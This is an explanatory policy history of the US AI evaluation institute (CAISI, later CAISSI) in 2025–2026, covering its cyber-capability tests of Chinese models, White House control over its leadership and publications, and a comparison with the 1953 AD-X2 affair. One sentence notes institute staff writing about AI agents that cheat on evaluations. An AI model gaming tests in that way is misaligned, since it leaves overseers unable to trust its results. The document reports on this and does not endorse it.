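CAISI took some care to be fair to Z.ai. It used the company's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5–10%.

The joint test with the UK institute was faster and narrower. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published their results a week later, before the company's target date for releasing the weights. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they ran only a few cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

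In one test, Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

In the second test, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

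The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given a way in. They also warned that their simulated network had no defenders, did not penalize setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. The speed of the work suggests that the April 2024 partnership was still working well more than two years later, after a change of government in both countries.

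### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in a statement that later disappeared from NIST's website. In the same statement, NIST said it had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. It did not name the partners, but presumably meant OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had signed in 2024.

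The institute had therefore announced agreements with five developers, up from two. xAI was the most notable addition because it had kept its distance from the institute in 2024.

The basic exchange was the same as in 2024 and still voluntary. CAISI wrote the new agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with changes in the technology. They also provide for classified testing, which goes beyond Lutnick's statement that had put CAISI in charge only of unclassified evaluations.

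Staff from other agencies comment on the tests through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce and may also take part in them. This gives the testers access to secrets and specialist knowledge that NIST lacks. It also gives CAISI a regular audience inside the government for results it never publishes.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a lot for a small team, including some of advanced models that companies had not yet released. NIST did not list the evaluations or say whether the total included tests from before the renaming or several tests of the same model. The number is good evidence that the work continued and that companies kept cooperating, but it can't show how thorough the tests were or whether any company changed a model because of them.

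### Protection or narrowing?

Many observers thought at the time that little had changed except the name. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's main role as "more or less the same". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said its core mission would continue and credited bipartisan support. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted him as welcoming its attention to both American and foreign models.

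On this reading, the new name protected the team. A president who had revoked his predecessor's AI order was unlikely to defend a body called the AI Safety Institute, but he could support a centre that measured America's lead over China. Later events fit this well. The Action Plan gave CAISI more to do, Lutnick publicised its work, and more companies signed up. But this is an inference from those events, since no official is known to have described the renaming as a way to save the team.

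Carvao (2025) saw a real change of purpose, arguing that the government was turning from long-term risks and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition.

The published work partly supports him. In 2024 the institute tested whether Claude could improve other machine-learning models, a skill that might let AI systems speed up their own development. None of the benchmarks in the 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 measures this skill. CAISI may have tested for it privately, but outsiders can no longer see the results.

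The choice of which models to report on publicly has changed more. In late 2024 the institute published long reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since the renaming, CAISI's main published evaluations have all been about Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, gives scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview only to show how GLM-5.2 compares. The institute was created because of the risks of American models, and it still studied them, but it mostly reported on them to the government and the companies.

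In other respects, the narrowing was less severe than the documents suggested. The political tests called for in the Action Plan appeared in the reports of September and December 2025 but not in those on V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. CAISI's staff also wrote about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which would have fitted easily into the old institute's safety work.

The institute kept Lutnick's six tasks when it dropped the name he had chosen and became CAISSI in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeated them almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

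## White House control of the US institute in 2026

By spring 2026 CAISI had more partners and more work than the AI Safety Institute ever had, but White House officials were increasingly deciding who ran it and what it published. Public documents and government spokespeople confirm some of this, but most of what is known about the motives comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

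### Collin Burns's four days as director

Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISI's director in April. The White House removed him after four days. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the Washington Post reported that he had to leave once officials realised he had worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Some officials thought the dispute led to Burns's removal, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times republished in June.

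Officials could also reasonably have worried about a conflict of interest, since Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, but nobody in the administration seems to have raised this publicly. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had himself led work at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend.

Burns's removal probably made the job harder to fill. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do learned at one of the few companies that build such models. A candidate from one of those companies now had to consider what would happen if that company fell out with the president.

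Chris Fall took over about a week after the news that Burns, an outsider to the administration, had been removed. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He came to CAISI from a job advising the deputy commerce secretary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

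### The deleted announcement

On 5 May CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the following Monday, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

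The Journal's unnamed sources later said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI. This explanation is plausible because the order gave testing work to other agencies, whereas the announcement presented CAISI as the government's tester. There is no sign that the agreements themselves ended. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as it always had.

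### The June order and the halt to publication

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Republican senator Ted Budd set out its main terms in a letter to two White House officials later that month. According to Budd (2026), Trump told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. They would also decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

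Specialists from both security agencies had advised the institute on its 2024 test of OpenAI's o1, and now they would help run a separate process. Some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Journal's sources. The same week, the White House published a national-security memo that mentioned security officials in a section on AI threats but left out CAISI.

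On 9 June the Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Her quoted reply neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

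Some officials saw the halt as part of a contest over who would evaluate models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more. OpenAI urged officials to preserve CAISI's power and publicly called for it to have more resources. The company had a stake in the outcome because it had worked with CAISI for almost two years and security officials might be more willing to delay a release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment no matter who did it.

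Despite the halt, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July and then a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute. Officials may have allowed exceptions for Chinese models, whose weaknesses they had good reason to publicise, or enforced the instruction loosely. By November, however, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

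CAISI's main published evaluations already covered only Chinese models, so the halt changed little for reports on American ones. But it removed a public check on how Chinese and American models compared. Budd wanted the evaluations to continue because they helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He supported a strong role for the NSA, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

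### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Within days of the Journal's report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. CAISI's tests seem to have had little to do with the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported the shutdown on 13 June in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

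The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then lifted them, saying that Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

CAISI apparently tested at least one of the models a few days before Anthropic took them offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on that model's capabilities. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Commerce, which includes CAISI, formally made the decision, but Transformer described the real process as a struggle among people with access to the president. They included Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

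Politico named seven officials who took part in discussions when the White House first responded to Mythos. They were Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, Jeffrey Kessler (the Commerce under secretary for industry and security) and three White House aides. None of the seven worked for NIST.

Fall became involved the following Monday, when he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, kept pushing for terms friendlier to industry. It isn't clear who judged that Anthropic had done enough. CAISI would have been the obvious choice after those meetings, so its technical advice may have mattered more for lifting the restrictions than for imposing them.

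Around the same time, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with administration officials. Less is known about this case. Transformer reported that the administration delayed the model and then approved it, and that CAISI again had only a minor role. The report did not name the people who made the decision.

Influence of this kind is hard to see from outside, because a test result could have alarmed officials who never mentioned its source. Elected leaders are also entitled to overrule their technical advisers. But no law required the officials who blocked Mythos to look at CAISI's results first, so CAISI's influence depended on whether they wanted its advice.

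### Fall's resignation

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The named participants included Commerce and Homeland Security but not CAISI, NDTV noted.

Fall resigned the same month, after three months as director. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed his departure on 20 July, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, NIST's director and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, also became CAISI's acting director.

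An unnamed Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been interim, according to Bennet. That may be true, since the administration had needed someone quickly after it removed Burns, and Raman had reportedly spent recent weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post. But the administration also had a reason to play down the departure of a second director in three months. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but the institute still had no permanent director on 8 November, almost 16 weeks later.

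Raman could at least speak for the institute with the authority of NIST's director. But he also had to run the rest of NIST, so he probably could not give CAISI as much attention as a full-time director would.

### Questions from Congress

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August. They asked what legal authority it had for restricting access to AI models, what standards it used, and how it would balance security against American leadership in AI. They called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it could push customers towards Chinese models.

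Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick ten days later. Khanna (2026) asked why the White House had ousted Burns and Fall, why CAISI had removed its documents about the testing agreements, and why officials had blocked its reports. He also asked how Commerce would measure the risks of Chinese models while CAISI had no permanent director. He wanted answers by 1 September.

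Khanna's claim that the White House had ousted Fall was less well supported. The reports he cited included the Journal's article, published six weeks before Fall left, and Transformer's, which still described Fall as CAISI's head. Commerce called his departure a resignation, and there is no public evidence that anyone forced him out.

Khanna's main complaint was that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's own AI Action Plan required it to study them. He was right that the results had disappeared, but they were already missing from the DeepSeek V4 report of 1 May, a month before the June order, so the halt to publication cannot be why they first disappeared. CAISI may have stopped running the political tests or decided to keep the results private.

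None of these legislators could force Commerce to answer, because their party was in the minority. They also had little reason to expect a reply, judging by the department's record with Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. On 16 October she told Lutnick that Commerce had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint covered the whole department and did not single out CAISI.

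### "Super Intelligence" and the new name

In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Transformer had earlier reported that CAISI's role would be "crucial". The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not tell what that role would be.

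The institute's name changed next. On 29 September, after a White House lunch with the heads of AI companies, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law allowed. He argued that the new term better captured the technology's promise, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

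NIST complied quickly, editing its main web page on AI the day after the order. The page dates from 2017 and is now called *Super intelligence*. CAISI took the name CAISSI that autumn.

This renaming order covered every federal agency, whereas the 2025 renaming was aimed at the institute. It did not change what the institute tests. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explained that Trump provisionally defined "Super Intelligence" as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. He also asked officials to develop a possible new definition within 60 days.

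The term is still awkward for a measurement agency. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, but CAISSI's job includes telling officials how capable real models are. A reader could easily mistake a CAISSI report on an ordinary model for a claim that the model is superintelligent.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of OPM, the federal personnel office. It reports directly to Trump and Wiles, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

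The Force has 120 days to make recommendations, although Trump could extend its work or move it elsewhere. TechRadar reported that the Force would review how AI companies report breaches and cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, all areas in which CAISSI works. None of the Force's four leaders comes from NIST or the Commerce Department. Kupor's agency also hears appeals from dismissed probationary employees, including any at CAISSI.

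### An informal line to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and feared repercussions for current staff. The story did not name the office. It may have been the Super Intelligence Force, but this is unconfirmed. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

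CAISI formally reports to Raman, who reports to Lutnick. An informal reporting line to the White House would affect whom its staff brief first and whose requests they act on, even with no public order establishing it.

Supporters think closer ties to the White House could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a good argument in the events of June, when people close to the president decided what happened to Mythos with little input from the institute, the government's main testing team. Regular contact might have put its results in front of those people before they acted.

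The British case offers some support for this view. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer judged that her institute had more influence across government than CAISI. But the UK institute is also much better funded and has more than three times the staff, so it is hard to say how much of its influence comes from Leung's advisory role. CAISSI's annual allocation was no larger in November than in July, so any financial benefit from closeness to the White House had yet to appear.

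Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is already good evidence that it is willing to withhold information. The Journal's sources blamed White House officials for the deleted announcement and the halt to publication, and the White House kept its own testing framework private. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that required secrecy, and that this pushed aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

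Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But the UK institute's testers decide themselves which findings to withhold, while the June instruction, as the Journal described it, covered CAISI's model assessments in general.

No one has produced evidence that officials changed a finding. The GLM-5.2 report is some evidence that they didn't, at least up to July, because it showed a smaller American lead than CAISI had found with DeepSeek V4 in May. An administration that wanted to exaggerate America's lead would have had reason to change or suppress that result. Outsiders could no longer check for interference this way once CAISI stopped publishing.

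Pressure on the findings could also work against a company. The White House removed a director who had worked for Anthropic, and the administration later restricted Anthropic's models. Officials who dislike a developer might want a harsh assessment of its next model, just as officials close to another developer might want a lenient one. Either kind of pressure would make CAISI's results hard to trust, even if its scientists did the tests well.

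Being formally under Commerce didn't protect CAISI from the White House, which removed Burns and reportedly stopped publication while the institute still answered only to Lutnick's department. The White House could already intervene when it chose, so the informal line may make less difference than critics fear. It does make interference harder to trace, since a request in conversation may leave no record for Congress to obtain.

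### What was left by December

The institute still had skilled people in July, including Christiano. The Associated Press mentioned departures in November but did not say how many people had left or whether any were testers.

CAISI also kept its access to models, although this still depended on the companies' consent. No developer is reported to have withdrawn from its agreement, and OpenAI had lobbied on CAISI's behalf. But the companies now had other ways to get their models checked. In a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September, they agreed to work with independent auditors. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also been promoting outside evaluation firms, whose access the companies can limit. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role that left for government testing.

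CAISI's tools still worked in July, when it helped assess Kimi K3 within a week of the model's release. The usefulness of its tests to American developers is less certain. Transformer found that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but the comparison suggests that Britain's larger team was finding more.

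CAISSI kept its official mandate but now shared the most urgent part of that work with more powerful agencies. Budd's summary of the June order mentions only cyber capability, so biological and chemical risks may be where the institute still has the clearest role of its own. The Super Intelligence Force could change that with its recommendations in early 2027.

CAISI's clearest loss was in its freedom to report. Congress may be able to recover some of the missing information. Democrats won both chambers in November and will gain the power to issue subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony) on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Khanna and Lofgren could then get answers to the questions that Lutnick's department has so far been free to ignore. A subpoena could also reveal what CAISI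 found about Mythos before the June order, but it would not restore the scientists' right to publish later results.

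## The 1953 dismissal of the director of NIST's predecessor

In March 1953, when NIST was still the National Bureau of Standards, a new administration forced out the director, Allen Astin, after the Bureau found that a commercial product did not work. Astin got his job back permanently within five months. The administration had also withdrawn the Bureau's publications on the product, and they apparently never went back into circulation.

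### What AD-X2 was supposed to do

The product was Battery AD-X2, a powder for car batteries. Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator, sold it from Oakland, California.

The plates of a lead-acid battery carry a paste of very fine particles and sit in dilute sulfuric acid. As the battery discharges, the paste turns into lead sulfate, and charging turns it back. If the battery stays discharged for long, the sulfate crystals grow into a hard mass that the acid can barely penetrate. The battery then gives little current and is difficult to recharge. An early brochure claimed that Ritchie's powder restored about 70% of discarded batteries in this condition. Merle Randall, a distinguished retired chemist whom Ritchie had hired as a consultant, approved the claims.

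Slow charging, with some discharging in between, can revive such a battery without any powder. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, explains that Ritchie's instructions told customers to do this. A customer who followed them could therefore end up with a better battery and credit the powder. The only way to find out whether AD-X2 helped was to charge some batteries the same way without it.

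The Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. Its chemists found that AD-X2 was about 47% magnesium sulfate and 43% sodium sulfate, which are Epsom salt and Glauber's salt with most of the water removed. Many earlier additives had contained the same two salts.

### The tests

The Bureau was not a regulator. It normally tested commercial products only when another agency asked, and it avoided naming brands in public. Testing for regulators cost about $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05% of the Bureau's budget.

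The Bureau's battery scientists first tried AD-X2 in 1949, for their own information. They then tested several additives for six months on five badly sulfated batteries, leaving one cell in each untreated for comparison, and saw no benefit. In January 1951 the Bureau published these results in a pamphlet, Circular 504, along with an Army trial on 200 batteries that had also found no benefit. The pamphlet referred to the additives by code. But the Bureau had already let the National Better Business Bureau, a private body concerned with honest advertising, name AD-X2 in a bulletin and distribute 50,000 copies.

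Ritchie's quarterly sales fell by almost half during 1951. He got his distributors to complain to Congress, and 28 senators wrote to the Bureau.

Astin became acting director that autumn and offered Ritchie a test using a procedure they would both accept. In June 1952 the staff numbered the batteries and added AD-X2 to half of them at random, and only Astin knew which half. Afterwards a panel that included Ritchie's people inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart.

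Ritchie rejected the result over a detail that nobody had put in writing. He had wanted staff to replace some acid with water whenever the acid became too dense. The powder makes the acid slightly denser, so the Bureau worried that only the treated batteries would get the extra water, which would spoil the comparison. Astin thought they had settled on a higher density limit and equal treatment for all the batteries, but Ritchie said he had never agreed to that.

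Tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then seemed to contradict the Bureau. Staff of the Senate's small business committee had asked MIT for independent tests, and in December 1952 the staff announced that the results fully supported Ritchie. They left out a comment by one of the MIT scientists, who could not say that the effects he saw would be useful in normal driving. The Bureau tried to reproduce eight of MIT's findings and confirmed one, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. This happened only in acid much weaker than a working battery contains.

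### How Weeks forced Astin out

Sinclair Weeks, a businessman, became commerce secretary under President Eisenhower in January 1953. He already thought well of AD-X2 because a company he had helped run had used it and liked it. On 24 February the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to the senders, marked "Fraudulent". Weeks helped get the Post Office's order suspended within days.

He gave the wider dispute to an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, who had run a pen company. On 4 March Sheaffer told the Bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives. A Commerce official also told the Bureau's publications chief to burn every copy of Circular 504, but the two settled for locking the copies away. The head of the Bureau's photographic laboratory photographed the underlying data to preserve it. The National Bureau of Standards finished its full account of the tests, *Report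 on Battery Additives* (1953), in April. Under a notice on its cover, only the Commerce Department could release it to the public.

Sheaffer asked Astin to resign on 24 March. This was legal because the director served at the president's pleasure and had no civil service protection. But NIST notes that no administration had asked a Bureau director to resign before, since everyone had treated the post as professional.

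Weeks explained himself to the Senate committee a week later. His one good point was that other agencies acted on the Bureau's findings, even though it had no power to regulate, so a mistake could ruin a small company that could not fight back. The Bureau had also made itself look partial by helping the Better Business Bureau to name the product. Weeks also said the Bureau was not objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place", which many people took to mean that scientists should produce politically acceptable results.

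Weeks's case is weaker still because Astin had proposed a better course before being dismissed. Astin had urged Weeks in writing to have outside scientists examine both the Bureau and its battery work, but Weeks never replied.

### How scientists and staff reacted

A column that ran in about 300 newspapers made the dismissal public on 31 March, the day Weeks testified. That morning a former president of the American Physical Society telephoned Enrico Fermi, then its president, and asked him to act. Fermi strongly disliked politics, according to the history of science magazine Distillations, but he agreed. On 3 April, according to History Today's *AD-X2*, employees arriving for work found two dozen carnations at the gates with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions.

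The Federation of American Scientists protested the next day and the Physical Society four days after that. The historian Martin writes in *Acid Test* that dozens of scientific organisations eventually censured the dismissal. APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024) recounts that Astin spoke to about 500 physicists on 1 May. He barely mentioned the dispute and talked instead about what government scientists need in order to do good work.

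As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to resign. The threat was most serious in the divisions that developed weapons, whose head, W. S. Hinman, warned on 13 April that industry was frequently offering his people very well-paid jobs. He wrote that the divisions would be useless within a year unless someone resolved the matter fairly and openly, and that any disturbance would set back the country's guided missile programme.

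### The National Academy of Sciences

Weeks had promised the Senate an expert review of the Bureau, and he also wanted the National Academy of Sciences, an independent society of leading researchers, to examine the AD-X2 work. Detlev Bronk, the Academy's president, refused unless Astin stayed in the meantime. Bronk also sat on the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a group of outside scientists that by law reported to the secretary each year, and its other members were unhappy too. On 17 April, the day before the resignation was to take effect, Weeks announced that Astin would stay until the reviews were finished, but stressed that this was temporary.

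The Senate committee held five days of hearings in June. Its chairman, Edward Thye, kept asking why experienced businessmen would continue buying a useless product. Astin replied that a fleet owner's experience would be useful evidence if he treated half his batteries and maintained both halves the same way. Thye was not persuaded, but he told Astin he would like to have him as a friend.

Weeks then asked the Visiting Committee to suggest candidates for director. It unanimously recommended Astin, and in late August Weeks took him back permanently as "a member of my team". Weeks also removed the Bureau from Sheaffer's supervision, and Sheaffer resigned in September.

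The Academy's committee on the additive reported on 30 October. Its ten members included chemists, engineers and two statisticians. They had studied the Bureau's methods, the claims for AD-X2 and the evidence behind those claims. They judged that the Bureau's battery testing was excellent and that the data supported the Bureau's view that AD-X2 was worthless. They advised the Bureau not to test it further.

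Martin (2025), writing in *Physics Today*, puts Weeks's final decision at about the same time as the Academy's reports. The official history cites a Commerce statement and newspaper stories from August, which make it much more likely that he decided before the reports. If so, the Academy's findings could not have won Astin his job back, and its refusal to start work without him did much more to get him reinstated.

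### What the Bureau lost and gained

The second outside review, led by Mervin Kelly, president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, changed the Bureau far more. His committee thought weapons work had grown too large for a measurement laboratory. The armed forces had supplied 80% of the Bureau's budget in fiscal 1952, during the Korean War, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*. On 27 September 1953, four weapons divisions with 2,000 people moved to the Army and the Navy.

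The Bureau lost those employees, but they remained in government, about 1,600 in Washington and 400 in Corona, California, at the same sites as before. According to the official history, AD-X2 was only part of the reason for the move, which might have happened anyway. Still, by October the people whose threats to leave had most alarmed officials in April no longer worked for the Bureau.

Kelly's committee also called the fall in the Bureau's basic research since 1950 "tragic" and wanted it reversed within two years. The recovery took longer. The Bureau's best years began towards the end of the decade, and the Soviet satellite launches of 1957 eventually helped increase its funding, so the recovery was only partly due to the AD-X2 affair. Scientific societies soon began sending outside experts to review each part of the Bureau every year, as the committee had also proposed.

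Astin remained director until 1969, and Weeks became one of his strongest supporters. But the committee recommended that the commerce secretary share responsibility for policy on testing commercial products, and the Bureau eventually gave up that work. It could do so because the testing was a small part of its work, but an AI testing team could not make the same concession, since testing companies' products is most of its job.

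The Bureau's findings cut Ritchie's sales in 1951, but he kept his business and suffered little lasting harm. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order the day before Weeks reinstated Astin. The Federal Trade Commission accused Ritchie of false advertising in 1954. After 103 sessions, its examiner decided that the testimony of satisfied users balanced the scientific evidence, and the commission dropped the case in 1956. It acted against him only in 1960, after he began advertising AD-X2 as government-approved.

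Circular 504 stayed in an attic at the Bureau, and NIST's historians could find no sign that anyone ever lifted the ban on distributing it. White House officials reportedly halted CAISSI's publications in June 2026. The Circular 504 case is a discouraging precedent for CAISSI because it suggests that restrictions on an agency's reporting can remain even after its director is reinstated.

### What a small AI testing team lacks

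Martin argues that the scientists won a political victory rather than a scientific one. The timing supports this, since Weeks first gave way six months before the Academy judged the tests. The Senate committee also never accepted that AD-X2 was useless. Weeks gave way because he had angered people he needed. The Academy could refuse to provide the credible review he had promised, and the government needed its missile engineers.

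A small AI team has much less leverage. Its scientists can also find better-paid jobs, but their leaving would not stop a weapons programme, and the National Security Agency now helps to run a separate process for testing models. An official who wanted the work moved there might welcome their resignations. Tenure would make protest safer for them, as it may have in 1953, although the official history credits the outside job offers and does not mention tenure. Leverage like the Academy's also depends on the administration wanting an outside review.

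Circular 504 had been public for two years when the Commerce Department withdrew it, so journalists and physicists could read for themselves the argument Astin was losing his job over. Today, if officials suppressed a CAISI finding before publication, outsiders might not know there was anything to defend.

Other laboratories could also buy AD-X2 and test it. Their results gave the Academy plenty of evidence to judge, though they did not settle the argument, because two of the six main military test sites reported good results and MIT's work confused the public for months. Outsiders can repeat some of CAISI's work on models with public weights, but not its work on unreleased American models or on models that companies supplied with their safeguards removed. AI results also go out of date quickly. The Academy took about six months to vindicate the Bureau, and a developer may well replace an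 AI model in that time.

Physicists had little money at stake in battery additives, so they could defend the Bureau without seeming self-interested. But many of the people best qualified to defend an AI testing team work for the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI in 2026, though it had its own reasons for preferring CAISI to the security agencies.

Astin succeeded partly because of his reputation and conduct. The Visiting Committee had doubts about him at first and considered using the dispute to replace him with someone it preferred. But Astin had worked at the Bureau since 1930, kept out of politics and showed no bitterness, which Martin thinks made him an ideal person for scientists to rally around. His predecessor, Edward Condon, was an outspoken liberal who had resigned in 1951 under attack from anti-communists in Congress. Collin Burns, whom the White House removed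 from CAISI after four days, had no time to build a reputation there.

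## Congress and the US institute's legal footing and budget

Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards by statute in 1901. That law did not protect Allen Astin's job in 1953, but it had created the Visiting Committee that later recommended reinstating him. The US institute has no founding statute. Commerce Department officials created it, and Congress pays for it through a line or two in the agreement on NIST's yearly budget.

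### What a statute would change

In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it new tasks through a press statement. He could probably have closed it, or merged it into one of NIST's laboratories, almost as easily. The organisation charts in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* show the agency's laboratories and its facilities office, but not CAISI. If the institute closed, NIST would still have to work on AI standards by law, but no law requires NIST to test companies' models.

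Congress might hear about a closure in advance. In April 2026, NIST notified the subcommittees that write its budget about a separate reorganisation, mostly of its semiconductor offices. Members could object to closing the institute and threaten NIST's next budget, but no law established the institute, so they would have none to enforce.

If a statute established the institute, an administration could lawfully abolish it only by persuading Congress to repeal the law or by waiting for the law to expire. Transformer wrote that this stability might also help attract talent. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led the effort in the House, argued in January 2026 that it was unhealthy to have "every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

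But a statute doesn't provide money. Support in Congress has done more than its 1988 statute to protect NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) noted that the administration's 2027 budget would end the programme's $175 million of funding and all 89 of its NIST posts. House appropriators put the full $175 million back in their own bill, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.

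A statute can't make officials use the body it creates. Congress set up the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, in a 2020 law on AI research. By late February 2026, the panel had not held a public meeting since Trump returned to office, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*.

### Which agencies disappear

Political scientists have reached very different estimates of how often American agencies disappear. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, or 85%, still existed in 1973, so about one in 300 disappeared each year. His method missed any organisation that the government created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. Those short-lived bodies are probably the best comparison for a new testing team.

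David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed. Political turnover was one of the main causes, because it brought an agency's opponents to power. In a 2004 article, Lewis found that agencies designed to be insulated from the president lasted longer. Insulation can mean placing an agency outside the departments or giving its leaders fixed terms.

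Congress usually has to legislate for that kind of protection, so the finding gives some support to the case for a founding statute. But it suggests that the statute's terms matter a great deal, and a law that leaves the institute inside a department, under a director the secretary can dismiss, would add little protection.

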